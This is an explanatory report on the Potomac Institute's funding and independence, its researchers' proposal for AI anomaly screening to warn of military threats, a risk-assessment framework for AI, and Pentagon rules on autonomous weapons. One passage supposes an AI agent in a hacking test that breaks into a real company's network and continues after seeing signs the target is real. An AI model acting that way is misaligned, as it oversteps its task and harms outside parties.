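# The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies on Military Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy

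## What is the Potomac Institute, and who pays for its work?

The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies is a nonprofit research organization in Arlington, Virginia, that advises the United States government on science, technology and national security. Federal contracts supply most of its income, and its clients include the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Artificial intelligence is one of many subjects the Institute studies. Its staff and fellows have written about military AI mostly in short articles for the Institute's journal, STEPS ("Science, Technology, Engineering, and Policy Studies"), including a proposal to use AI to warn of military threats. In 2026 the Institute also hosted a series of webinars on trusting and buying AI for defense.

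Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that otherwise take human intelligence, such as recognizing a ship in a photograph. A large language model is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text, and often images, to predict and generate text. Autonomy is a system's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Human control is a responsible person's power to decide, approve or stop what a system does. A system can have autonomy and still be under human control. For example, a drone may pick its own route while an officer decides whether to fire.

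### The claim to a congressional legacy

According to the Potomac Institute's *Mission* page, the organization carries on the legacy of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small agency that once advised Congress. Congress created OTA in 1972 to get early notice of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Its founders wanted expertise from outside the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees relied on the testimony of "the very scientists who will spend the money". The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents that OTA produced over the two decades after its creation. Congress ended the office's funding in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government. Critics' main charge was that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere, though they had also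 called its reports slow and costly, and some had called them biased.

The Potomac Institute was incorporated in Delaware on March 3, 1994, according to *Financial Statements and Reports Under Uniform Guidance*, its audited accounts for 2022. That was at least nine months before the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed, although some sources say the Institute opened afterward. The Institute has added to the confusion itself. Its twentieth-anniversary note dated the end of OTA to 1994 and described the Institute as a replacement for it. The Institute may well have grown into that role later, as its federal tax exemption dates from February 1996, after Congress had cut off OTA's funding.

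The same note makes a more modest and more believable claim. "Clearly, the Institute has not replaced the OTA," it says, but the Institute had taken up some of the questions OTA would have faced. It had also reviewed a couple of the first technology assessments by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that has since taken over part of OTA's job.

*Congress's own think tank* (2014), a journal article on OTA's legacy, explains that OTA set out the implications of a technology without recommending specific policies, and that it answered to a board of senators and representatives from both parties. The Institute does recommend policies, and it calls itself a think and "do" tank because it also helps its clients carry them out. OTA existed so that Congress could check the claims of executive agencies, whereas the Institute's income comes largely from those agencies.

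### Contracts, centers and people

The Potomac Institute sells services to the federal government. Its *About us* page lists strategic planning, program development, technology assessment and forecasting, research studies, and communications and outreach. Much of this is staff work for an agency rather than academic research. According to the Institute's *About* page, resident scholars, senior fellows, outside affiliates and a Board of Regents do the work. The regents are mostly prominent figures from defense, intelligence, science and business. Six of the 37 regents listed in the Institute's *STEPS* (2025) issue are retired generals or admirals.

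Besides its contract work, the Institute publishes reports and books, teaches courses and holds public events. AI has not been prominent in this program lately. In 2026 the Institute featured a March report on the architecture of military space systems and an October summit on economic statecraft at the top of its home page. Its journal comes out irregularly, with issues in March 2024, December 2024 and July 2025, and no newer issue as of August 2026.

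Several of the Potomac Institute's centers have had some bearing on AI, but most of them seem to have closed. The Center for Emerging Threats and Opportunities worked from the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory in Quantico, Virginia, as an in-house think tank for the Marines. The Center for Revolutionary Scientific Thought held seminars and conferences to find and foster what the Institute called bold ideas in science and technology. Neither appears on the Institute's *Centers* page of December 2025, which lists only the Global Competition Project and the International Center for Terrorism Studies. The omission is only weak evidence that the Marine Corps center closed, since the Institute ran it as a division for a client rather than as one of its academic centers. Of the two centers listed, the Global Competition Project is closer to AI. It studies how the United States should compete with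 other countries in technology and trade.

Michael Swetnam founded the Institute and ran it until his death in September 2020. He had spent nearly 25 years in the Navy, on active duty and in the reserve, and had also worked for the Director of Central Intelligence, where he helped present intelligence budgets to Congress. Jennifer Buss, a biochemist who joined as a research fellow in 2012, succeeded him as chief executive. In announcing the change, the Potomac Institute noted that she had "written and won dozens of proposals", which suggests that the job requires this skill. General Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps who had been with the Institute from the start, became chairman of the board at the same time. Gray died in March 2024, and the Potomac Institute's *Dr. Jennifer Buss* profile now lists her as both chief executive and chairman.

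Robert Hummel, the chief scientist, is the Institute's central figure on military AI. He trained as a mathematician, taught at New York University from 1980 to 1997, and researched computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. He spent nearly nine years as a program manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. His projects there included automatic target recognition, software that identifies known military objects such as tanks or ships in sensor data. He joined the Institute in 2009, spent four of the following years on loan to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, and returned in 2020.

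He is still chief scientist. The Potomac Institute's *Dr. Robert Hummel* profile, as of March 2026, adds that he serves customers in DARPA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense and is the main author of a forthcoming Institute book on machine intelligence. It also calls him a member of the Center for Revolutionary Scientific Thought. The profile is probably out of date on this point, though the center may survive in some form.

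### Where the money comes from

The Institute's revenue in 2022 was $13.33 million, according to its audited accounts, and $13.23 million of it, or about 99 percent, came from contracts. According to the accounts, the sponsors of these contracts were "primarily agencies of the federal government". The education program earned $46,319, and sponsorship brought in $25,000. The Institute bills for its government work at rates that come from the Defense Contract Audit Agency, the Pentagon's auditor of contractors.

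The accounts show that the government is the Institute's main customer, but they itemize only $996,400 in federal research awards, less than eight percent of the contract revenue. Of that, $913,756 came from the Navy and $82,644 from the Department of Energy, both through other companies. The accounts don't show which office paid for which study, or how much of the money went to work on AI.

Later figures suggest the same dependence on a smaller scale. Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings, reports that the Institute received $11.66 million from its programs in 2023 and nothing from grants or donations. Craft, a company-data service, puts total revenue at $11.9 million in 2023 and $7.2 million in 2024. By Craft's figures, revenue fell about 39 percent in one year.

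A drop of that size would strain the Institute's finances. At the end of 2022 it had net assets of $4.7 million and $19.1 million in remaining payments on an office lease that runs to December 2032. It has no regular donations to cover a shortfall, so it has to keep winning contracts.

### "Fiercely independent"

The Institute describes itself as "fiercely independent", meaning that it is independent of any federal or state agency and owes no special allegiance to any private concern. This is accurate about its governance, since it is a private nonprofit with its own board, but much less convincing about its funding.

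An agency could influence its advisers without dictating a conclusion, because it chooses which questions to pay for and whether to hire the same people again. Advisers therefore have a reason to go easy on the programs the agency favors, and perhaps a stronger reason to find that more study is needed. Hummel also worked inside an intelligence agency for four years while he belonged to the Institute, which adds to the concern. In 2022 the Institute paid five of its board members, or their firms, a total of $357,368 for consulting, including $151,000 to Gray, then the chairman. Such payments are lawful, and the accounts describe them as arm's-length, but they mean that some of the people responsible for guarding the Institute's independence also earned money from its contracts.

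In its *Academic Integrity* policy, the Potomac Institute promises not to base the outcome of a study on what a sponsor wants, and to accept money only in service of its mission. Its researchers must separate fact from opinion, attribute opinions in a way that shows possible bias, weigh opposing views and state how uncertain their findings are. Several senior advisers contribute their judgment before the Institute gives its advice. These rules are sensible, and a reader can check some of them against a published report, for instance by seeing whether it includes opposing views. But outsiders cannot check the promise about sponsors without knowing who paid for the report and what they had hoped to hear, and the Institute itself conducts the review meant to enforce it.

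OTA's history offers the Institute a partial defense. OTA was also funded by the client it advised, and many readers still found its reports balanced and authoritative. But that client was Congress, whose two opposing parties both sat on OTA's board, and its assessments informed a public debate in which others could challenge them. A study for a single Pentagon office may have neither oversight from opposing sides nor public scrutiny.

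*Is AI Ready to Help Win Wars?* (Hollan and Hummel, 2024) proposes a new program to develop AI that screens large amounts of data for signs of danger. DARPA is an obvious candidate to fund this research, and Hummel's profile lists DARPA among his customers. That connection is a reason to judge the proposal on its technical argument and to give little weight to Hummel's standing as an independent expert. It does not make the proposal wrong, and people who know an agency well are often the best placed to suggest what it should do next.

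### Whose views appear in STEPS

STEPS articles are not positions of the Institute. According to the journal's disclaimer, the views in it "do not necessarily reflect" those of the publisher, the Institute or the editors, and the 2025 issue adds "any Government Agency" to that list. In *From The CEO*, Buss describes the journal as one way to document the Institute's "academic and philosophical debates", and says its articles grow out of the Institute's programs and courses or out of ideas from staff and affiliates. An article by a senior fellow therefore shows what that fellow thinks and that the Institute found it worth printing.

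Hummel's views are harder to separate from the Institute's. As chief scientist, he is responsible for the scientific standard of its studies, and he is also editor-in-chief of its journal, STEPS, and writes for it. When he argues for a program there, readers in government will probably take his view as close to the Institute's, despite the disclaimer, although formally it remains his own.

The journal is also less demanding than an academic one. Full articles run from 2,000 to 5,000 words and go through in-house review, while academic journals normally use outside referees. STEPS invites opinion pieces as well as scholarly ones. Its pieces on AI are best read as informed argument from people with long experience of defense research.

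The contract studies may be more rigorous or more cautious than what the Institute's fellows have published, and their advice to the Pentagon on AI may be different. Work for defense and intelligence clients often goes unpublished, and some of it may be classified. In 2022 the Institute spent $17,319 on printing and publications and $3.5 million on subcontractors. These figures are consistent with an organization that does most of its advising privately, but they are only a rough guide because they leave out the time staff spend writing.

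## How would its researchers use AI to warn of military threats, and would it work?

Lois Hollan, a senior fellow at the Institute, and Robert Hummel want AI to learn what is normal in large streams of data and pass on to people only what departs from it. They proposed this approach, called anomaly screening, in STEPS in March 2024 as a research program for national security. Parts of the idea work on simulated data. Whether it would work on real data depends largely on how many false alarms (harmless items flagged as threats) it would raise. They do not estimate that number or any other error rate, and their article includes no experiment or budget, although they expect the models to take a lot of labor and money.

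### Too much data for too few analysts

Armed forces have long relied on purpose-built sensors such as spy satellites. Hollan and Hummel argue that phone videos, social media posts, news commentary and search queries now often bring the news sooner. They sort digital information into six kinds:

- Owner-disclosed open-source data, which people post or publish for anyone to use free of charge. It may be untrue.
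- Volunteered information, such as private tips to the police, intelligence agencies or news outlets.
- Accessible open-source data, which anyone can buy, such as newspapers and commercial satellite images. The government faces restrictions on how it uses this material.
- Profiling information, which companies collect by tracking people online and sell to advertisers, political campaigns and data brokers.
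- National technical means, the government's own satellites and other collection systems, which supply classified information.
- Purloined information, which intelligence services steal by hacking or espionage.

Hollan and Hummel give several examples of the value of open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly available material. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, professional and volunteer analysts reviewed imagery from more than 13,000 videos. The investigative group Bellingcat used public material to examine Russia's role in the downing of flight MH17 in 2014. The Ukrainian company Molfar found that missiles Russia was firing at Ukraine came from a factory near Moscow. Because such findings are not classified, officials can discuss them openly.

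People still do most of this work, searching, interpreting and cross-checking material from many sources, often with little time. Researchers used to complain about the ratio of "pixels to pupils", meaning there were far more images than eyes to look at them. Hollan and Hummel think the ratio is now much worse, so that analysts must choose what to look at.

### Why target recognition falls short

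Automatic target recognition software, which Hummel once worked on at DARPA, already does some of the looking that people would otherwise do. Its developers specify a target's features in advance, such as the shape of a tank, and the software searches sensor data for a match. To recognize something more complex, such as preparations for an attack, a system looks for enough known signs, each of which is also an object or activity that somebody has specified.

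The method therefore has trouble with threats that nobody has described. Hollan and Hummel are thinking of propaganda, deepfakes, foreign influence and civilian technology in military use. Machine learning, in which software learns from examples, was supposed to make recognition more flexible, but they argue that it can fit its training examples too closely and fail when conditions change.

They also complain about false alarms. Even a precise description of a tank will match some things that are not tanks, and more data brings more of these mistakes, which people then have to check. Hollan and Hummel conclude that a tendency to excessive false alarms makes recognition systems "worthless". That is too strong a verdict on the whole technology, since they also write that automation is already replacing human analysis of sensor data. But it is fair to judge any warning system, including theirs,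 by its false alarms.

### Screening for what is not normal

Hollan and Hummel would use AI to judge whether a scene is normal, rather than to identify the kind of tank in it. In their example, a group of tanks is moving through a downtown area where tanks are not usually present, and their presence matters much more than their exact model.

To catch this, developers would first collect images, text, audio and other records as training data, leaving out unusual events so that the model did not learn to treat them as ordinary. They would then train the model on what is normal for that place or type of place. It would have to analyze different kinds of data together, because an image may be unremarkable until one compares it with what people nearby are posting.

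Real attacks are rare, so developers would also use generative AI to simulate them and train the system on the results. A simulated incursion might include pictures of tanks, alarmed posts from residents and a jump in related searches. Once in use, the system would compare incoming data with its model in real time, discard what looked normal and send the rest to teams of analysts who cover the region. The analysts would then confirm or reject each warning, since tanks might belong to an invading army or to a parade.

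The simulations raise some of the same problems as target recognition. People have to imagine the threats being simulated, and a system that learns from them may miss threats nobody thought of. Without the simulations, the system would be better able to detect unexpected threats, but it would also flag any unusual event, such as a street festival or a power cut. Hollan and Hummel want a system that is both broad and selective, but they do not say how developers should balance the two.

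### The arithmetic of false alarms

An invented example shows how selective the system would have to be. Suppose it screens 10 million items a day, 100 of which matter, and catches 90 percent of those. It would produce 90 real warnings a day. The number of false warnings would depend on its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags.

| False-alarm rate | Real warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are real |
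|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, only about one warning in 1,100 would be real. If each check took five minutes, it would take more than 1,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts to check a day's warnings. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001 percent, two analysts could do the job.

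If *p* is the share of items that matter, *d* the share of those that the system catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of warnings that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For about half the warnings to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be roughly as low as the share of items that matter, which is very low for something as rare as an attack.

Hollan and Hummel's partial answer is to use a mix of sources to confirm that something is wrong. If two independent sources each have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, both will flag the same harmless event only 0.01 percent of the time. But requiring both to agree also misses more threats, because two sources that each catch 90 percent of threats will agree on only 81 percent. The sources must also be independent. A false rumor can spread from social media to the news and then to search queries, and a system could count it as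 three separate confirmations.

### Can a model of the normal detect the abnormal?

The technical case for the proposal rests on large language models. Because these models can generate realistic text and images, Hollan and Hummel infer that the models have captured the statistics of what is normal in both, and conclude that it "should be possible" to detect what is not normal.

Older research shows that this last step can fail. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained image models on photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. Such models can compute an image's likelihood, a measure of how well the image fits the patterns in the training data. The house numbers should have had a lower likelihood than new photographs of animals and vehicles, but they had a higher one.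 One model needed an average of 3.46 bits per dimension to encode the new photographs and only 2.39 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The same happened with several other pairs of image collections and with three families of models.

Researchers soon found ways to reduce the problem. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) traced much of it to simple images, which tend to get high likelihoods whatever they show. Correcting for complexity made the models effective detectors. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed testing whether an input is typical rather than whether it is likely. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the single most likely series of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical series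 has about 600 heads, so 1,000 in a row would be suspicious. Their test caught several cases that likelihood had missed.

Hummel made a similar point about fakes in *Government Opportunities for AI Technologies*, a December 2024 essay that the Potomac Institute printed in full in STEPS. He argued that data outside the normal pattern can give early warning, while data that fits part of the pattern too closely may be fabricated. So the proposal does not have to rely on likelihood alone. The early failures are a reason to test the detector separately, even if the model's output looks realistic.

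Language models have had mixed results in recent tests as anomaly detectors. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (2026) compared two general-purpose models with specialized detectors. The better of the two, DeepSeek-V3, averaged an F1 score of 0.47, 10.46 percent below the best specialized detector. (F1 combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of anomalies caught, and a perfect score is 1.) *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) tested models on computer logs, which record what software does. Smaller models flagged nearly everything as anomalous, and larger ones still flagged many normal events. Results improved substantially when the models also received similar log entries for comparison, which supports Hollan and Hummel's emphasis on curated data about what is normal.

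Larger models alone may not solve the problem. In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (2026), the benefit of size varied across three collections of logs. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) covered seven types of text anomaly, and no model was best on all seven. But several of the models in these studies, such as GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B, are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what AI can now do.

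The proposal would be more promising if the language model only described the data and a separate program picked out anything abnormal. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, used language models to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A separate program then looked for texts whose numbers were far from the rest. In their tests on news, social media posts and scientific publications, the quality of the embedding mattered most, and simple programs that measure distance did as well as deep learning. However, spam among emails, one of their examples of an anomaly, is much easier to define than a threat among all the data from a city.

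### The closest test so far

US intelligence agencies were already funding a similar idea when Hollan and Hummel wrote. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) invited bids in 2022 for a program on human movement. The program aimed to model normal movement around the world and send alerts about worrying anomalies, according to ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023). IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* says existing models could help study migration or the spread of disease but were too coarse to detect subtle anomalies with confidence.

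According to IARPA's *HAYSTAC* page, teams simulate a population's movements, insert unusual activity and try to detect 80 percent of what other teams have inserted. Simulation is necessary because nobody has a large set of real movements with every anomaly correctly marked. In *NUMOSIM*, Stanford, He and colleagues (2024) call accurate marking at that scale "nearly impossible", so they simulated a Los Angeles with 200,000 inhabitants. Some of its anomalies happen once, such as a visit to an unusual place. Others only stand out over time, as when someone who used to visit a place monthly starts going every weekend.

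With IARPA funding, Rahman, Gudavalli and colleagues built a system that turns months of each person's movements into a grid, with a row for each day and a column for each time of day (*Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection*, 2026). The grid lets the system compare a person's Tuesday morning with other mornings. They scored its precision, the share of flagged people who really were anomalous, averaged over looser and stricter settings. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores no higher than the share of all people who are anomalous.

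The system scored 0.65 on simulated Los Angeles data and 0.78 on simulated Tokyo data, where only about 0.5 percent of people were anomalous. That is far better than guessing. It scored a perfect 1.00 on another Tokyo set, but 46 percent of the people in that set were anomalous, so the result is a poor guide to a search for rare threats. The system had more trouble finding the exact time of an anomaly. Its score fell to 0.20 on the first Tokyo set, where 0.009 percent of the five-minute periods were anomalous. Those periods were still nine times as common as the items that matter in the invented example above.

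Detecting anomalies would be even harder in real life. Rahman and colleagues trained their system on labeled anomalies from the same simulations, and they leave open how well it would work when people move house or change their routines. A military warning system would have to handle larger changes, since a war can alter what is normal within days.

Their cases also show that an anomaly may not be a threat. One simulated person visited 86 places in 24 hours, most of them new, spent much more time near nightclubs than usual and stopped five times in unpopulated areas. The system correctly flagged the day as unusual, but in real data a day like this could have a harmless explanation, such as a birthday.

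### Deception and privacy

An enemy would try to look normal. HAYSTAC's teams also aim to generate artificial movements that detectors catch only 10 percent of the time, and if they succeed, other governments could presumably learn to do the same. An army could also hold exercises near a border until tanks there looked ordinary, or flood social media with false reports until analysts stopped believing the warnings. Hollan and Hummel want to keep unusual events out of the training data, but they do not discuss an adversary who puts them there on purpose. Hummel's later idea of looking for data that is too normal would help against crude fakes. He adds that access to a detector should be limited because forgers could use it to improve their fakes.

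In the 2024 article, Hollan and Hummel acknowledge concerns about civil liberties but write that new sources of data can improve security "without impinging civil rights". They offer no argument for this, though they note that there is controversy over existing programs such as New York's police camera network and the fusion centers through which federal, state and local agencies share information.

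Unlike a search for tanks, screening requires processing data about everybody to learn what is normal, and the better the system does this, the more personal the data may become. Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi (2026) argue in *IBAD* that human movement is too varied for a single standard of normality. Their system describes each person's day as a mixture of common patterns, for instance 70 percent workday, 25 percent leisure and 5 percent staying at home, and compares it with that person's past. This should prevent many false alarms, but it requires a history of each person's habits. Rahman and colleagues warn that such systems could be misused for surveillance, and call for limits on how much data operators collect and how long they keep it.

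Hummel took the issue more seriously in December 2024, when he called anonymity a particular challenge for early warning. A system could watch for changes in a district without storing names, which might be enough to detect the tanks. Protecting people whose posts or movements set off a warning would be harder, because an analyst may need to know who they are to check the warning.

### What would people still do?

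Under the proposal, AI finds unusual data and people decide what it means. Hollan and Hummel expect analysts to "easily corroborate or deny" each warning. Some checks would be easy, such as looking at another camera to see whether there are tanks in the street, but finding out why the tanks are there could take much longer. The proposal covers only warnings and doesn't address who should control weapons.

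Hummel's December 2024 essay extends the point to government as a whole. He argues that AI will still need human input and labor, though of a different kind, so officials are wrong to see it as an alternative to human intelligence. People have to collect, label and curate the data before a model can learn from it, and then interpret the patterns it finds. He would use the same method to look for disease outbreaks, supply chain problems and geopolitical confrontations.

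Part of his reasoning is out of date. In the 2024 article, he and Hollan wrote that AI systems do not reason beyond their training or adapt to new situations. By late 2026, AI systems had reasoned beyond their training, by any ordinary standard, when they solved mathematical problems that had stumped experts for decades. Nobody had found the solutions before, so they could not have been in the training data.

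This doesn't undermine the screening design, which never depended on the premise. Hollan and Hummel stress that their system would only model statistical patterns and would not have to reason. Better reasoning could even help if a second AI system checked the warnings before analysts saw them and passed on fewer false ones. Analysts would then have less to do than Hummel expected, but someone would still have to be accountable for deciding whether to believe a warning.

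Analysts cannot correct the opposite mistake, a real threat that the system discards as normal, because they never see it. Spot checks of the discarded items would hardly help, because in the invented example the 10 important items missed each day would be mixed in with about 9.9 million harmless ones. A better check would be to insert simulated threats into the live data, as HAYSTAC's teams do with simulated movements, and count how many reach the analysts.

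## What do its publications say about AI risk, ethics and human control of weapons?

The Institute's journal has published a general method for assessing the risks of AI. But the Institute has said very little publicly about who should decide to use force or how to test autonomous weapons. The Pentagon and other think tanks address these questions in more detail.

William Regli's *Assessing the Risks of AI*, which the Potomac Institute published in STEPS in July 2025, sets out a method for assessing AI risk. Regli, a professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, advised the Biden White House's science office on modeling AI risk, according to Dartmouth Engineering. Hummel, the issue's editor, called the method "a rational process" in the introduction and added that it would work for new technologies in general.

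### What is AI, and what new threats does it pose?

Regli describes a public argument between "boomers", who expect AI to make people rich and productive, and "doomers", who fear it will threaten human civilization. He thinks a useful discussion of risk has to establish what AI is and what new threats it poses.

Regli defines AI in its widest sense as any program that senses the world and acts in it. That includes chess programs and expert systems, which apply rules that people have written down, as well as large language models. Engineers can follow how a chess program chooses a move, but they have trouble explaining how a language model composes a sonnet about gene editing. Regli therefore considers the risks of expert systems more manageable.

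A definition this wide would also cover a digital thermostat, so officials cannot use it to decide which systems need extra scrutiny. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends a more practical approach, in which the Pentagon would stop looking for a comprehensive definition and instead list the characteristics that make a system hard to test or maintain.

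Regli argues that the danger of AI depends on how people apply it, not on the technology itself. Each risk combines the probability of a triggering event with the severity of the harm it would cause, and people can reduce either one. Traffic rules, for example, prevent crashes, and seat belts make crashes less deadly. Regli also mentions airworthiness certificates and procedures against phishing and online fraud. Society still accepts some accidents and pays for insurance, and he expects it to treat AI the same way.

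He borrows a three-step process from computer security. Planners list the ways people might use AI, then work out how each use could go wrong, through bad actors or unforeseen circumstances. Finally, they look for a way to make each failure less likely or less harmful.

### Fake comments and better scams

Regli works through two examples, both civilian. In one, somebody uses a language model to flood a government agency with comments that seem to come from different people. The Army Corps of Engineers asks for public opinion before engineering projects, and the Environmental Protection Agency does so before making rules. One person could now send either agency a million comments. Regli wants agencies to verify that comments come from humans. Checking identities would stop one person from posing as thousands, but it would not show whether a real person had used AI to write a comment.

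The other example is fraud. Criminals already befriend people online over weeks or months before taking their money. AI lets them do this to many more people at once and fake the voice of a victim's child asking for bail money. Regli's remedies are mostly old ones, such as daily withdrawal limits, second signatures on accounts and checks on wire transfers. They work regardless of which AI model the criminal uses.

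Regli also warns of harm to bystanders. Data centers compete with homes and businesses for electricity and can add to pollution, and developers train models on work that belongs to other people. He compares these side effects to the cleanup of the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, which he expects to take centuries and cost tens of billions of dollars. He writes that people could have predicted many such harms but ignored them until they happened.

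### Does existential risk get too much attention?

Regli's most disputable claim is that existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple civilization, attracts "inordinate attention" because it is dramatic. He thinks this crowds out more realistic assessments of likely harms. He compares society to a frog in slowly warming water, too preoccupied with catastrophe to notice the ordinary problems raising the temperature.

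He gives little evidence for this. He does not measure attention or spending, and he supports his description of the doomers with a single newspaper article from 2016. The claim is most plausible for politics, since a congressional committee has limited time and a hearing on extinction may replace one on fraud. It is weaker for research, where work on severe risks can also reduce ordinary ones. For example, limiting what an AI system can access protects against both small and disastrous mistakes.

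The comparison to seat belts and airworthiness certificates has a bigger problem. Cars and aircraft became safer through a long series of accidents that society as a whole survived, so investigators could study each crash and engineers could change the next model. Regli expects AI to improve the same way when he writes that failures reveal limits and so lead to improvements, as they did on the early railroads. That approach cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Even for lesser disasters, his own example of Hanford shows how expensive waiting can be.

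Regli's method of multiplying probability by severity doesn't favor ordinary risks. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill 1,000 people a year, while another has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 100 million. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year for the first and 10,000 for the second. Regli could object that nobody knows the second probability, and that if it were 1 in 10 billion, the expected toll would be one death per century. But that uncertainty is a reason to study the hazard. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) applies a similar method to global risks from AI, treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, a common approach in national security.

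The line between ordinary and existential risks may also be less clear than Regli suggests. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses the same image of a frog to argue that smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe. AI would gradually weaken economic and political structures until a further shock caused an irreversible collapse. Regli himself fears that machine-written text could undermine the bureaucracies that modern societies depend on, which sounds much like an early stage of the same process.

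### AI agents that exceed their tasks

In 2025 Regli wrote that AI systems would need "far greater agency" than they had at the time to pursue ill intent toward humans. But an AI agent can do harm without ill intent by going further than its task allows.

Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills and tells it that its targets are simulated. But a configuration error has connected the test network to the internet, and the agent breaks into another company's computers. It finds signs that the target is real but continues its task.

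Regli's framework covers much of the subject of risk, ethics and human control. He warned that when a person gives an AI agent a task, its actions "may create collateral damage", and his process accounts for failures from unforeseen circumstances. He advises engineers to build controls around the people and the machine together. A properly isolated network would have prevented the break-in, whatever the agent did.

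The example fits less well with Regli's statement that "focusing solely on fixing AI technology is a largely specious goal". The network error gave the agent an opportunity, but a more careful agent would have stopped once it saw signs that the target was real. Developers therefore have to improve both the model and its surroundings. Regli also contrasts realistic accidents with sentient machines that mean harm, but he leaves out a serious possibility between the two, that a capable agent could do enormous damage while single-mindedly carrying out a task. Many warnings about catastrophe concern this kind of agent.

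Real failures could give the AI field some of the experience that made aviation safer, but only if investigators can examine them. At an event on recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

### Who decides to use force?

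Regli gives one example of a weapons failure, a drone that misidentifies its target and attacks the wrong one. He considers this far more plausible than a sentient machine that wants to hurt people. To reduce the risk, he suggests keeping a human in the decision "or requiring multiple verification steps" before the weapon is used. The second option would allow software to do all the verifying without a person.

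Keeping a human in the decision may not help much either, because an officer who sees only the drone's own label for a target, such as "enemy truck", has little basis for overruling it. The analysts in Hollan and Hummel's warning system could at least consult other sources. Regli does not discuss how much time or information the person would need, or what the drone should do if it lost contact with its operator.

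*Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a one-paragraph note in the Institute's journal STEPS, summarized a memo in which Navy Secretary Ray Mabus set a goal of bringing robotics and AI into the fleet. According to the note, the Navy would ideally develop systems that could act autonomously but were "not necessarily free-thinking". The note named a drone launched from aircraft carriers, an underwater vehicle and an unmanned boat as candidates. It did not discuss ethics, who would approve an attack or how the Navy would test the systems.

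The Institute's Marine Corps center was a more likely place for detailed work on the subject. Its *About the Center for Emerging Threats and Opportunities (CETO)* page dates the center to November 2000, when a Senate subcommittee directed its creation, and includes major studies and formal papers among its main products. The Institute's *Academic Centers* page now lists it under "Past Centers", confirming that it has closed.

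Bill Powers, a former Marine officer and a research fellow at the center, told a conference in Dallas that "robots are coming" and that potential adversaries could use similar technology, according to Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2017* (2017). In April 2018 Powers gave a talk in Arlington on autonomous systems in surveillance, humanitarian work, training and armed conflict. The Potomac Institute's *Research Fellow Speaks at Unmanned Systems Symposium* summarizes the technical advances the military would need, including better machine learning and power storage, but does not mention who would decide to use force.

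The Potomac Institute's website tags six STEPS items as AI, and none has a title about autonomous weapons. The closest is Hollan and Hummel's *Is AI Ready to Help Win Wars?*, which is about warnings rather than weapons. Another, the Institute's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), is about commercial driverless vehicles. The list is incomplete, since it omits Regli's article. Little from the Institute on autonomous weapons is publicly available, but that isn't evidence of its position. The center may have studied the subject for the Marines.

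### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It allows such weapons but requires that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase The Cipher Brief's *Swarming the Battlefield* quotes from the original version. The Pentagon kept this requirement when it revised the directive in January 2023.

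The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the directive leaves open what counts as "appropriate". A commander could exercise judgment by approving every strike, or by choosing when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. This flexibility lets one policy cover very different weapons but makes violations hard to identify. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the Army War College, proposes principles for using lethal autonomous weapons.

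Much of the disagreement is about speed. Doug Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told The Cipher Brief that future weapons would have to act too quickly for people to make the decision. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called human control over the use of force "a moral imperative" and said it was needed to ensure accountability. Wise's argument is strongest for defense against incoming missiles, when there may be only seconds to respond, and much weaker when a drone can circle above a suspicious truck while an officer checks again.

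The 2023 version of the directive also requires realistic testing to show that a weapon will work as intended against an enemy who adapts to it. The military must test the weapon again after changes. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander has set, it must stop or ask an operator for input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. Exceptions include some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships. The Pentagon may have amended these rules since 2023.

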